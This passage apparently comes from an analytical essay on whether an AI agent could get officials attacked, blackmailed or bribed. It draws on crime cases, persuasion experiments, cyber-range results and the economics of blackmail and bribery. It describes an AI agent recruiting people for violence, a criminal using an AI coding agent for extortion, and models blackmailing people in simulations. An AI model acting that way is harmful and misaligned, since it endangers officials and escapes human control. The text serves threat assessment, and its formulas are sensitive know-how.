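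Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules based on keywords, prices and the number of workers wanted. The rules flagged 52 tasks, of which the coders had judged 51 abusive, so just under 2% of the flags were false alarms. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested the rules on the same posts they had already read and labelled. The rules would probably do worse on new posts, and worse still against someone who had rephrased a request to get past them. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since the six classes contain only 35 tasks in total. The exercise does show that a good deal of the abuse was obvious and that the site had left it up.

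None of the six classes covers violence. Only 14 tasks required anyone to be at a particular place, and requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no worker on record. One of the researchers applied for a task and followed an Instagram page as it required, but was never accepted or paid. Workers sent in tens of thousands of applications, so many people are willing to run errands for software, or for an employer they can't identify. The study has no data on whether any of them would hurt someone, and anyone trying to hire a person for violence would have reason to avoid a public website that keeps a copy of every request.

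### Whether AI systems could talk people into it

A worker who knows what the task is must be willing to do it, so evidence about persuasion is relevant. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the experiment most similar to recruitment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first had a text conversation with an AI model, some with a professional fundraiser whose firm had raised money for the same charity, and a control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

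The AI model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase the fundraisers achieved. In the other experiments, AI models also changed people's opinions on British policy questions more than champion debaters did. The models' advantage seems to have come from writing long messages full of factual claims almost instantly. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human writing, they did no better than coached debaters.

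Some of this would plausibly carry over to crime. Criminal networks also recruit strangers by text message. Participants were bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones and found both about equally persuasive, so lying would not make a recruiter much less persuasive. A model can also hold thousands of conversations at once.

But giving away 21 pence of money one has just received is very different from killing someone, because it is legal, kind and carries no risk for the giver. The result also depended more on the size of gifts than on the number of givers. Compared with the fundraisers, the model raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points, while those who did give gave about 13 pence more of their pound. The first figure is more relevant to recruiting a killer, because the recruiter needs someone to agree at all.

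The effect of persuasion can also fade with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the effect of AI on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and after about four and a half months they could detect no effect on a new decision to donate. A recruit may change his mind within days of agreeing, although a model that kept talking to him might prevent that. Nobody has tested repeated conversations.

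The biggest difference is that people who turn down an offer to commit murder can go to the police, whereas participants who were not convinced to donate kept their pound. No experiment on donations can measure how many people would report such an offer. The models were also strongest at using facts and arguments, and it is doubtful that these are what bring people into violent crime.

### How criminal networks and states recruit

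Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls the business of arranging attacks for others "violence-as-a-service". Networks often direct these attacks remotely and recruit and instruct young people online, according to *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025). An attack may involve an instigator who orders and finances it, a recruiter who finds someone to carry it out, and facilitators who handle weapons, transport or payments. The recruits, some of them children, respond to promises of money, status or belonging (Adnkronos, *Violenza su commissione*, 2026).

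Europol launched an international task force called GRIMM in April 2025, and it led to 280 arrests in its first year, according to Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026). It also identified more than 1,400 people linked to the violence-for-hire trade, according to Euronews (2026). Fudzilla's *Europol taskforce crushes online violence-for-hire gangs across Europe* (2025) breaks down the 193 arrests of the first six months into 84 recruiters, 63 perpetrators, 40 enablers and 6 instigators. The instigators, who ordered the violence, were only about 3% of those arrested. A low share is expected because one instigator can be behind many attacks, but it also fits Europol's view that distance protects the people at the top.

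Working through recruits does not always protect organisers from arrest. In August and September 2026, police in Spain, Morocco and France arrested five alleged organisers and recruiters, some of whom had been on Europol's most wanted list. One was a 21-year-old Swede whom police suspect of involvement in around 20 serious violent offences, including murders. According to The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco*, he allegedly taught young recruits to use firearms and explosives and supplied the weapons. An AI agent might do some of the teaching, but it would need another person to supply the weapons.

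These networks do get people killed by directing violence from a distance, but their victims are largely rival criminals, who have no police protection and whose associates are reluctant to talk to detectives. Arrest figures also leave out the young people who ignored the offer, took the money and disappeared, or told a parent.

Attempts on officials are rarer, and the best documented ones failed. In 2011 Manssor Arbabsiar, acting for members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, tried to hire a Mexican drug cartel to kill the Saudi ambassador in Washington. The cartel member he approached was an informant for the US Drug Enforcement Administration, and a judge sentenced Arbabsiar to 25 years in prison. In 2022 the US Justice Department charged a member of the Guards, Shahram Poursafi, with offering $300,000 for the murder of John Bolton, a former national security adviser. Poursafi allegedly ran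 the plot from Iran, and the man he was counting on to arrange the killing was working for the FBI.

States have had more success with sabotage, which requires less of a recruit. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. The Russian mercenary organisation Wagner had recruited their organiser, Dylan Earl, online. According to evidence at his trial, his handlers later complained that he had acted too early and that a better-coordinated attack would have done more damage. In October 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years. The year before, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said that relying on proxies made Russian operations less professional and gave his service more ways to disrupt them.

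### Murder for hire

Private customers who look for a killer online do even worse. Dark-web sites, which people reach through anonymising software, have advertised contract killings for more than a decade. The best known, Besa Mafia, took its customers' money and killed nobody. Chris Monteiro, a British security researcher, got access to its records, and he and several journalists passed the names of intended victims to the police.

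Buyers placed genuine orders for murder on the site, although it had no real killers. Stephen Allwine, a Minnesota man, paid it thousands of dollars to have his wife killed. When nothing happened, he killed her himself in November 2016, and a jury convicted him of murder in 2018. A buyer can therefore be dangerous even when the seller is a fraud, and in this case the list of orders was an important warning.

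The other false sellers are undercover officers and police informants, who regularly pose as killers for hire. The owner of a parody website called Rent-A-Hitman also passes serious enquiries on to the authorities. These have included people seeking work as killers. In 2023 the FBI arrested a member of the Tennessee Air National Guard who had applied to the site for a job.

Contract killers do exist outside the internet. In *The British Hitman* (2014), Donal MacIntyre, David Wilson and colleagues used newspaper reports to find 27 contract killings by 36 killers in Britain between 1974 and 2013. The average fee was about £15,000 and the lowest was £200. Plenty of people who want somebody dead could find £15,000, so money is evidently a much smaller barrier than finding a person who will really do it and being sure that he isn't a fraud or a police officer.

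All these records are biased. Court cases include the customers who carelessly hired an undercover detective, while an unsolved contract killing may never be recorded as one, so the success rate of murder for hire is unknown. The cases do show how a plot can fail even when the principal is never in the same country as the victim.

### What an AI principal would have in common with a handler abroad

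The nearest human equivalent to an AI that hires people to carry out an attack is a handler in Moscow or Tehran who recruits strangers online under a false name. An AI can't be imprisoned, and the handler is out of reach of the police in the country where the attack is to happen. He also has a state's money and intelligence behind him. Such handlers are known to have arranged arson and vandalism, but hardly any successful attacks on protected officials in Western countries.

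Most of the reasons would apply to an AI agent too. It would have to judge from messages alone whether a recruit was sincere, and informants are good at faking sincerity. It would depend on the competence of people willing to commit a serious crime for a stranger, who are often young, impulsive or desperate for money. It could check the work only through the recruit's account or news reports. Anyone who was arrested would have the messages on his phone.

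Criminal networks partly deter disloyalty through fear. A recruit who knows that the gang can find his family may keep quiet. An AI agent can make the same threat, but it would have to hire someone else to carry it out, which would raise the same problems.

An agent could approach far more people than a human recruiter could, but as the calculation with ten recruits showed, every approach adds to the chance that someone reports it. Scale is therefore more useful for crimes in which people who refuse are unlikely to report the request. Few people call the police over an odd request to photograph a building, so an agent could use many workers to gather information with less risk of being reported than if it used them for violence.

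This argument has one real weakness, because the cases that became public are mostly those that failed, and they would not include an official's death that looked like an accident or an ordinary robbery.

### Assassination markets and criminal smart contracts

Since trust is such an obstacle, some people have wondered whether software could remove the need for it. In the mid-1990s Jim Bell, an American engineer, wrote an essay called *Assassination Politics*, in which he imagined a market where people bet anonymously on the date of an official's death. Anyone who wanted the official dead would add to the pot, and a killer could collect it because he would know the date in advance. No two participants would have to meet or make an agreement. Bell thought the threat would make government impossible, which he favoured.

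In 2013 somebody set up a website along these lines called Assassination Market, and the pot on Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reached about $75,000. Nobody is known to have died because of the site. One weakness of Bell's scheme was that whoever ran it could keep the money, as Besa Mafia did.

*The Ring of Gyges*, a 2016 computer-science paper by Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi, examined criminal smart contracts, which would pay rewards for crimes. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. It can hold money and pay it out automatically when a stated condition is met. A central requirement was commission-fairness, which meant that neither the person offering the reward nor the person earning it could cheat the other. Juels, Kosba and Shi argued that fair contracts were feasible for several crimes, including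 the theft of secret keys, and they discussed assassination as one of a class of physical crimes.

A program can check the theft of a key mathematically, but to confirm a murder it has to rely on a data feed, for example from a news service. The news will report that an official has died but not whom to pay. The proposed solution was for the claimant to register details of the crime in advance, as in Bell's scheme, so that the contract could match them with later reports. This excludes people who merely read about the death afterwards, but not someone who makes a lucky guess about a natural death. The contract also depends heavily on the feed, which its operator could withdraw as soon as anybody noticed its use.

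A contract like this guarantees the killer's payment, but it doesn't protect him from arrest, which is his main worry. Potential killers would have to be able to see the offer, so the police and the official's protectors could see it too and watch for anyone collecting the money. The police could also publish such offers themselves. Juels, Kosba and Shi meant their paper as a warning, and they suggested designing blockchains so that a group of trustees could disable a criminal contract.

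The idea matters for AI because it suits a principal with no legal identity. An agent that controlled some cryptocurrency could fund a contract without a bank account, a name or a reputation. It would still face other obstacles, because it would be advertising its intention to everybody and could not control who responded or what they did.

### Remote weapons

Using a remote machine instead of a hired gunman removes the risk that the gunman will inform on the plotters or lose his nerve. The most often cited case is the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior official in Iran's defence ministry whom Israel regarded as the head of a nuclear weapons programme. He died on 27 November 2020, when a remotely controlled gun fired on his car east of Tehran. Early Iranian reports described a group of gunmen at the scene. The fullest account is Ronen Bergman and Farnaz Fassihi's reconstruction, published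 in *The New York Times* in September 2021, which relies largely on unnamed officials.

According to that account, the shooter was outside Iran, and AI software helped with aiming by correcting for signal delay and movement. The software did not choose the target or decide to shoot. The shooting took less than a minute.

The preparations took most of a year, and Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, had been following Fakhrizadeh for much longer. It had planned an attempt on his life in 2009 but called it off. For the 2020 operation, people smuggled the weapon into Iran in parts, and others inside the country assembled and positioned it. They also arranged a way to confirm who was in the car before it arrived. Fakhrizadeh made their work easier by dismissing a warning from his own intelligence service and driving himself. Even so, the plan to destroy the weapon afterwards only partly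 worked, and Iranian investigators recovered much of it.

The remote gun replaced only the gunman, whose job was the most dangerous but took the least time. Mossad still needed people to gather information, move equipment and stay unnoticed in a hostile country, and each of them could have been caught or could have talked. An AI agent in Mossad's place could have done some of the analysis and perhaps the shooting, but it would have needed recruits as reliable as Mossad's to do the rest.

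Other remote attacks by states have also depended on people. The US Air Force said in 2011 that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. In June 2025, after about a year and a half of preparation, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in lorries deep inside Russia. Some of the drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying, which fits Krook's point about innocent agents. But an intelligence service had planned the operation, and its own people had built and loaded the cargo.

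Groups without a state's resources have tried simpler machines. Drones carrying explosives went off near President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela during a speech in August 2018, and others struck the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, in November 2021. Both men survived, but the attacks injured soldiers or guards.

Two failures are limited evidence, and the technology has advanced quickly since. The war in Ukraine has made small drones cheaper and more accurate, and some can now follow a target without an operator for the last part of the flight. An attacker therefore needs fewer people, and the reduction is probably greater for open-air attacks than for anything else in this field. Somebody still has to obtain the drone, arm it and bring it within range. Until robots can do that too, an AI system directing an attack has to find someone to do it and rely on that person to keep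 quiet.

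## Blackmail of officials

An AI agent could search for damaging information, write to an official and make demands without a body or a hired helper. The main obstacle to violence, the need for someone at the scene, therefore hardly applies to blackmail. Blackmail is difficult because the victim has to cooperate, often for months or years.

A blackmailer has to obtain leverage, make the threat credible, demand something the official can deliver, and keep the official compliant. AI helps most with obtaining leverage and much less with the rest, largely because an official has little reason to trust a blackmailer's promises.

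### When an official would give in

Let L be the official's loss if the material comes out, e₁ the chance of exposure if the official refuses, and e₀ the chance of exposure if the official complies. Refusing then costs e₁L on average. Complying costs e₀L plus C, the cost of doing what the blackmailer wants, which includes the risk of prison for abusing the office. An official who wants to keep the expected loss as low as possible complies if

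C < (e₁ − e₀) × L

For example, if e₁ = 0.8, e₀ = 0.4 and L = 100, the limit is 40. The official would leak a document at a personal cost of 25 but would not fix a contract at a personal cost of 60. If the official can dismiss the material as fake and L falls to 30, the limit is 12 and the official would refuse both demands.

The limit depends on the difference between the two chances of exposure. If e₀ were 0.7 instead of 0.4, the limit would be only 10, even if the secret were just as damaging and the blackmailer just as likely to publish it after a refusal.

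An official can also reduce L before answering the blackmailer. According to 24.kg's *Дипфейк-шантаж*, police in Kyrgyzstan advise people who receive fabricated sexual images of themselves to warn relatives, colleagues and superiors at once, because the warning makes the images useless to the blackmailer. This works less well for a true secret, since the warning reveals part of it.

Frightened people don't usually calculate expected losses, and blackmailers set short deadlines so that they don't have time to. The condition is therefore more useful for working out whether a change makes an official more or less likely to give in than for predicting what any one official will do.

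### Stealing secrets

Much of the material that could damage an official is stored on computers, and AI systems have become much better at breaking into them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability partly by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates that the length of these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had already exceeded that trend.

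AISI also lets models attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges. In the May results, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder range in 3 of 10. These networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

In December AISI published results from a better-protected network with no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

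AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, no security team was responding to the attack, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both readings are reasonable, because larger budgets would probably improve the models' results and a competent security team would probably worsen them.

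Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI expects open-weight models may have comparable abilities in 2027. That matters for blackmail because no company can monitor or cut off someone who runs such a model privately.

Governments are already dealing with AI-assisted attacks. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes a breach of the Canadian foreign ministry's export permit system, discovered on 25 November, and separate attacks on the European Commission and Britain's welfare and pensions department. Canada's foreign minister later said that the breach affected about 125,000 documents, according to SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026). Neither account mentions blackmail, and an export permit system seems unlikely to contain officials' private secrets.

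Still, AI makes it easier for a thief to exploit a haul of that size. A person reading one document a minute would need about 2,080 hours, or a year of full-time work, to get through 125,000. An AI system could sort them much faster and find those that mention a particular official. But whether a document is damaging often depends on context that isn't in the file, so a blackmailer who relied on the system's output would sometimes threaten an official with something harmless.

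### An extortion campaign run with an AI agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of AI-assisted extortion. In about a month, one criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal stole files and threatened to publish them, whereas ransomware gangs traditionally encrypt a victim's files and charge for unlocking them.

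Claude carried out parts of the break-ins, analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote a separate ransom note for each victim. The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 but were occasionally higher. Anthropic concludes that a single operator can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. It banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of activity, but by then the criminal had reached all 17 organisations.

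The campaign is good evidence that an AI agent can obtain leverage and turn it into a threat. It is weaker evidence about the blackmail of officials, because the criminal wanted money from institutions. An official with a private secret may have nobody to consult, unlike an institution, which can talk to its lawyers and pay out of its budget. Claude's plans for the criminal did list extorting individuals whose data was in the stolen files as another way to profit, but Anthropic doesn't report that he tried it, or how many of the organisations paid.

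### Impersonating officials

Criminals can also get secrets by pretending to be someone else. In May 2025 the FBI warned that, since April, people had been impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. The senders wanted access to the personal accounts of the recipients, many of whom were themselves current or former senior officials.

The campaign continued, and the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), a December alert, dates it back to 2023, earlier than it had first appeared. The impersonators had posed as members of Congress and as state, White House and Cabinet officials, and had also contacted officials' relatives and acquaintances. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025) reports that they asked about US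 policy, proposed meetings, and requested money or copies of personal documents. In a case that became public in July 2025, somebody imitating the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress.

The alerts describe attempts to defraud people and get into their accounts, not to blackmail them. But a personal account can contain years of private messages, and an official who believes he is talking to a trusted colleague may say something he would pay to keep quiet. Voice cloning has made impersonation much easier, since officials' speeches supply plenty of recordings. An official who called back on a number he already had would expose most impersonators, however good the voice.

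### Fabricated sexual images

Blackmailers who have no real secret to exploit can now use AI to fabricate compromising material. According to 24.kg, ten senior Malaysian politicians received emails demanding $100,000 and containing what looked like screenshots from sexual videos of them. The recipients included the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, and a former economy minister, Rafizi Ramli. A preliminary investigation found that all the images had been generated with AI within minutes.

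The attack took little effort, which probably weakened it. vb.kg's *От Малайзии до Кыргызстана* reports that all the emails came from one address and had the same wording. A politician who is the only one to get such an email has to persuade people that the video is fake, but once ten politicians have received it, hardly anybody will believe any of the videos, and L falls sharply for all ten. A blackmailer who invented a plausible story about one official would be harder to dismiss, but he would have to do more work and could threaten fewer officials.

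Audits of pornographic websites show how much material is available for blackmail. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) checked all 5,872 sitting members of the EU's national parliaments and found 138 women and nine men who were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. Countries with laws against deepfakes did no better than others, which Shultz attributes to weak enforcement.

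"Associated with" includes some pages that contain only a politician's biography and ordinary photographs, with a link to an app that generates nude images. MixNews' *Даже депутатский статус не защитил* (2026) reports that a September 2026 follow-up on the 720 members of the European Parliament found 50 members on such sites, 46 of them women, but sexual fakes of only eight. The number of politicians with fakes in circulation is therefore probably well below Shultz's 138, though people may also keep fakes that they never publish.

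Neither audit covered extortion. An image already on a public website is a poor basis for it, because the official can no longer prevent its exposure. The harm in these cases is mostly humiliation, which falls overwhelmingly on women and may drive some of them out of politics without anyone making a demand. An EU ban on AI tools for making intimate images without consent has applied since 2 December 2026. It may reduce the number of easy-to-use apps, but somebody who runs an open-weight model at home can ignore it.

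### Calling true material fake

If voters know that anyone can fabricate a video, a politician can also benefit from calling a genuine one fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. It reduces L when a blackmailer has real material.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured the effect in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as false, while a control group saw no response.

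The false denial raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations after a written report. In the first experiment, it reduced the share of participants who opposed the politician from 44% to about 33%. It also helped the politician more than silence or an apology did. It mostly failed against video, although denials that blamed political opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in one of the two video experiments.

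These gains are much smaller than the fall in L from 100 to 30 in the illustration. If a denial reduced the loss by a quarter, to 75, the limit for compliance would fall only from 40 to 30. The false denials also didn't consistently make people disbelieve the story, so some participants may just have wanted a reason to stay loyal. Such loyalty wouldn't help an official who mainly fears a prosecutor or a spouse.

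The experiments ran from February 2021 to November 2022, when convincing fake video was still hard to make. People who have since seen many realistic fakes may be more willing to believe a politician who disowns a real recording, and the difference between text and video may have shrunk. The scandals were also about offensive remarks. Voters could react differently to sexual images, which many would regard as private even if genuine, or to evidence of a crime. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with the kind of material blackmailers use.

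### The commitment problem

A blackmailer threatens to publish if the official refuses and promises to stay silent if the official complies. The official has reason to doubt both. Publishing uses up the leverage, earns nothing and may leave a trail, so the official may suspect a bluff. And a blackmailer who has succeeded once has every reason to come back. This is the commitment problem. In the yielding condition, doubt about the threat lowers e₁ and doubt about the promise raises e₀. If the two are equal, the limit is zero and the official gains nothing by complying.

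The ransom notes in Anthropic's case promised to delete the data after payment, but no victim could verify the deletion. Such promises are often broken. When Britain's National Crime Agency took over the systems of the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, it found data belonging to victims who had paid. Large gangs at least have a reputation to protect, because future victims won't pay a group known for cheating. Someone who secretly blackmails one official can't point to earlier victims whose data they deleted as promised.

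Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats, described a related difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A kidnapper wants to release his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim can make his promise of silence believable by giving the kidnapper a damaging secret about himself. A blackmailer could in principle reassure an official in the same way, but he would have to give up the anonymity that protects him.

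AI can make a blackmailer's threat to publish more believable, since the blackmailer could leave the decision to software that fear won't affect. It doesn't do the same for the promise to leave an official alone after they comply, because the official can't check that every copy of a digital file has been deleted. That promise would be even harder to believe from an AI system that blackmailed someone for its own ends, as models have done in simulations, because the threat of prison wouldn't deter it from making further demands.

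People still pay blackmailers, and this can be rational because compliance may delay exposure. A minister facing an election in three weeks may care little about exposure in a year, and e₀ could be quite low over those three weeks.

### Demands an official can meet

The extortionists in Malaysia and in Anthropic's case wanted money, which is easier for a victim to deliver than a public decision. A civil servant may need a superior's signature, and a legislator has one vote among many. If a decision depends on three officials and each independently has a 30% chance of giving in, the chance that all three do is under 3%. Any of the three might also go to the police.

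Small favours are much easier to extract. In April 2024 the British MP William Wragg admitted that he had given colleagues' phone numbers to a man he had met on a dating app, who had compromising material on him. The favour required no vote, signature or approval, so C was low for him. The numbers may have helped the man reach other people in Parliament. The story came out even though Wragg had complied. No public account suggests that the blackmailer used AI.

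An AI system could read minutes, organisation charts and procurement rules to work out which officials have the power to meet a given demand. It could also estimate what demands a victim would accept, much as Claude used stolen financial records to set ransoms. But it can't extend an official's authority, and colleagues and journalists are likely to question an unexplained reversal on a contested decision.

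### Keeping an official compliant

The limit applies to the total of all the demands the official expects, not just the first. If the limit is 40 and the official expects ten demands, they can average no more than 4 each. A blackmailer who wants lasting control therefore benefits if the official believes each demand is the last, but that belief is hard to sustain after the third or fourth.

Complying with a blackmailer can also give the blackmailer more leverage. In the mid-1950s the KGB, the Soviet security service, photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain. He passed naval secrets to the Soviet Union until his arrest in 1962 and was sentenced to 18 years in prison. Once he had handed over the first documents, his treason was a far more dangerous secret than the photographs. The KGB also paid him, which gave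 him a reason besides fear to continue. An official who reports the first approach does not give the blackmailer this second secret.

At this stage, AI could make the most difference in monitoring. A human handler has to follow an official's votes, statements and mood, and can manage only a few people at a time, whereas an AI agent could follow many and reply to each at any hour. However, the agent would be less able than a human handler to tell from messages whether an official was about to confess or whether the police had taken over the official's replies.

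A blackmailed official can end the arrangement at any time by telling someone. If the official has a 3% chance of doing so each month, the chance that they have told no one after two years is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. For ten officials acting independently, the chance that all have kept quiet for that long is below 0.1%.

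## Bribery of officials

An official who takes a bribe gains from it, while one who gives in to blackmail only avoids a loss, so the bribed official is less likely to go to the police. After the first payment, they would also be reporting their own crime. The principal's difficulties come mostly at the beginning, when the offer has to be worth the official's risk and somebody has to provide the money.

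### What an official would charge

Much of the economics of bribery starts from *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which deals with police officers and other enforcers who might sell their decisions. Suppose that an official earns a salary w and could earn w₀ outside government, and that someone offers a bribe b. With probability p, investigators discover the deal. The official then loses both the job and the bribe and suffers a penalty F, which stands for a fine or the money value of a prison sentence. An official who refuses keeps w. One who accepts has w + b if nobody finds out and w₀ − F otherwise, so accepting pays on average if

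(1 − p)(w + b) + p(w₀ − F) > w

Subtracting (1 − p)w from both sides leaves (1 − p)b + p(w₀ − F) > pw. Moving the second term to the right and dividing by 1 − p gives the smallest bribe worth taking:

b > p(w − w₀ + F) / (1 − p)

The bracket contains everything the official would lose on discovery apart from the bribe. If those losses total $2 million over the rest of a career, the official's price is about $222,000 when the chance of discovery is 10% and about $857,000 when it is 30%. Tripling the risk nearly quadruples the price because investigators are also more likely to confiscate the bribe.

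In the simplest version of the model, dismissal is the only penalty. Olken's *Corruption Lecture 2* uses this version to calculate how much a government would have to pay officials above their outside earnings to make them indifferent to a bribe. The premium is b(1 − p)/p, where b is the bribe and p is the probability of being caught. For a $50,000 bribe, it is $450,000 if p is 0.1 but about $117,000 if p is 0.3, so raising pay is an expensive way to make up for weak detection.

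In *Corruption in Developing Countries*, Olken and Pande (2012) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that real officials respond to incentives of this kind. They also found that the effects of anti-corruption policies often fade as officials find other ways to profit. Officials can therefore work to reduce the p in the formula.

### Silver or lead

A principal can also threaten the official. Let T be the harm that an official expects to suffer for refusing. Refusing now leaves w − T instead of w, and the threshold falls to

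[p(w − w₀ + F) − T] / (1 − p)

If an official would lose $2 million if caught and has a 10% chance of being caught, a threat they would pay $150,000 to avoid lowers the smallest bribe they would accept from $222,000 to about $56,000. If they would pay $200,000 to avoid the threat, no bribe is needed and the scheme becomes extortion.

Colombian drug cartels became famous for combining bribes with threats by asking judges and other officials "¿Plata o plomo?" (silver or lead). Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, model a pressure group that chooses how much to offer and how much to threaten. The group pays the bribe only if the official accepts, and has to carry out the threat only if the official refuses. In the model, the group always uses both. Threats reduce the size of the bribes, which makes corruption more frequent because the group buys favours that would otherwise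 have been too expensive.

An official who faces such a group is worse off whether they refuse or accept. If they refuse, they are punished, and the bribe is only just large enough to make accepting no worse than that. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that able people will stay out of public office where threats are easy to make. They count smear campaigns and malicious lawsuits as threats, and AI has already made similar attacks easier. Extortionists sent fabricated sexual images to Malaysian politicians with a demand for money, but the same images could accompany an offer of money and make a small bribe sufficient.

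The clearest real example in the paper involves threats without bribes. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors. Within two months it had killed two of them and 222 had resigned, nearly half of those threatened. The threats worked because FARC was known to kill people. The same demand from an unknown sender would be much less believable, and T depends on what the official believes.

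The model also implies that if a government makes officials harder to bribe, criminals may turn to violence. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found evidence of this. Better-paid politicians were significantly more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, and criminal groups attacked them more. The improvement came from politicians changing their behavior, not from higher pay attracting better ones.

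### What the formula leaves out

Most people who could profit from a bribe on these numbers don't take it. The obvious reason is conscience, which can be included as a cost m that the official bears whether or not anyone finds out. This adds m/(1 − p) to the price, so an official who would need $1 million to compensate for the guilt would charge about $1.1 million more than the formula suggests. Dal Bó and colleagues include a moral cost in one version of their model and also allow for officials who never accept. Salary data don't reveal m, and a principal who underestimates it exposes the attempted bribe to an honest official.

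Loyalty is harder to quantify, and it can either prevent corruption or lead to it. One civil servant may refuse a bribe out of loyalty to colleagues or the public, while another may steer a contract to a cousin without receiving any money.

The official also has to estimate p, and has reason to estimate it high when the offer comes from a stranger. In the FBI's Abscam operation in the late 1970s, agents posed as representatives of an invented Arab sheikh and offered members of Congress money for favours. Courts convicted a senator and six members of the House of Representatives. Officials who remember such cases have good reason to prefer a briber they know or one an acquaintance vouches for. The OECD's *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014), which analysed 427 cases of companies or individuals bribing officials abroad, found that three out of four involved intermediaries.

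### Buying a committee for pennies

Many public decisions require a vote. Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Bribing Voters* that under some conditions a committee can be cheaper to buy than one person, even though the briber needs a majority.

An earlier version of his paper gives the example of three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it for almost nothing, which would leave each neighbour worse off, say by $100,000. The neighbours decide by majority vote, and all three oppose the sale. Before the vote, the developer promises each of them one cent for voting yes, plus $100,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. The table shows one neighbour's result, including any loss from the sale.

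| How the other two vote | If he votes no | If he votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | $0.01 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | $0.01 |
| Both yes | −$100,000 | −$99,999.99 |

In the middle row, the neighbour's yes vote passes the proposal and costs him $100,000, but the developer covers the loss and adds a cent. In the other rows, his vote doesn't change the outcome, and voting yes earns him a cent. He is therefore one cent better off voting yes whatever the others do. All three neighbours reason this way and vote yes. Because the vote is unanimous, no single vote is decisive, so the developer owes no compensation. The developer pays three cents in total, and the neighbours lose $300,000 between them.

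Each neighbour would prefer all three to vote no, but each does better by voting yes. Talking it over helps only if they can make a binding agreement. Requiring a unanimous vote also helps, because every yes is then decisive and the developer has to pay all three in full. A second briber on the other side also stops the developer from buying the vote for nothing, although Dal Bó notes that the developer can still do so if entering the contest costs even a little.

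The trick works only if the developer knows how each official voted. If the ballot is secret, the developer can only offer payment for the result and has to compensate a majority in full, at a cost of about $200,000. Secrecy therefore stops the developer from buying the vote for almost nothing, but a developer who stood to make $1 million would still buy it.

Secret voting in a legislature prevents constituents from seeing how their representative voted. Suppose each member also loses an amount φ, such as the value of a seat, if seen casting a bad vote. Dal Bó finds that with public voting, the briber has to pay the lesser of 2($100,000 + φ) and 3φ. If φ is $10,000, the briber pays $30,000 with public voting and $220,000 with a secret ballot. If φ is $300,000, the briber pays $800,000 either way, but public voting lets voters remove the members who sold their votes. Dal Bó recommends secrecy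 unless the pressure from constituents is both strong and well informed.

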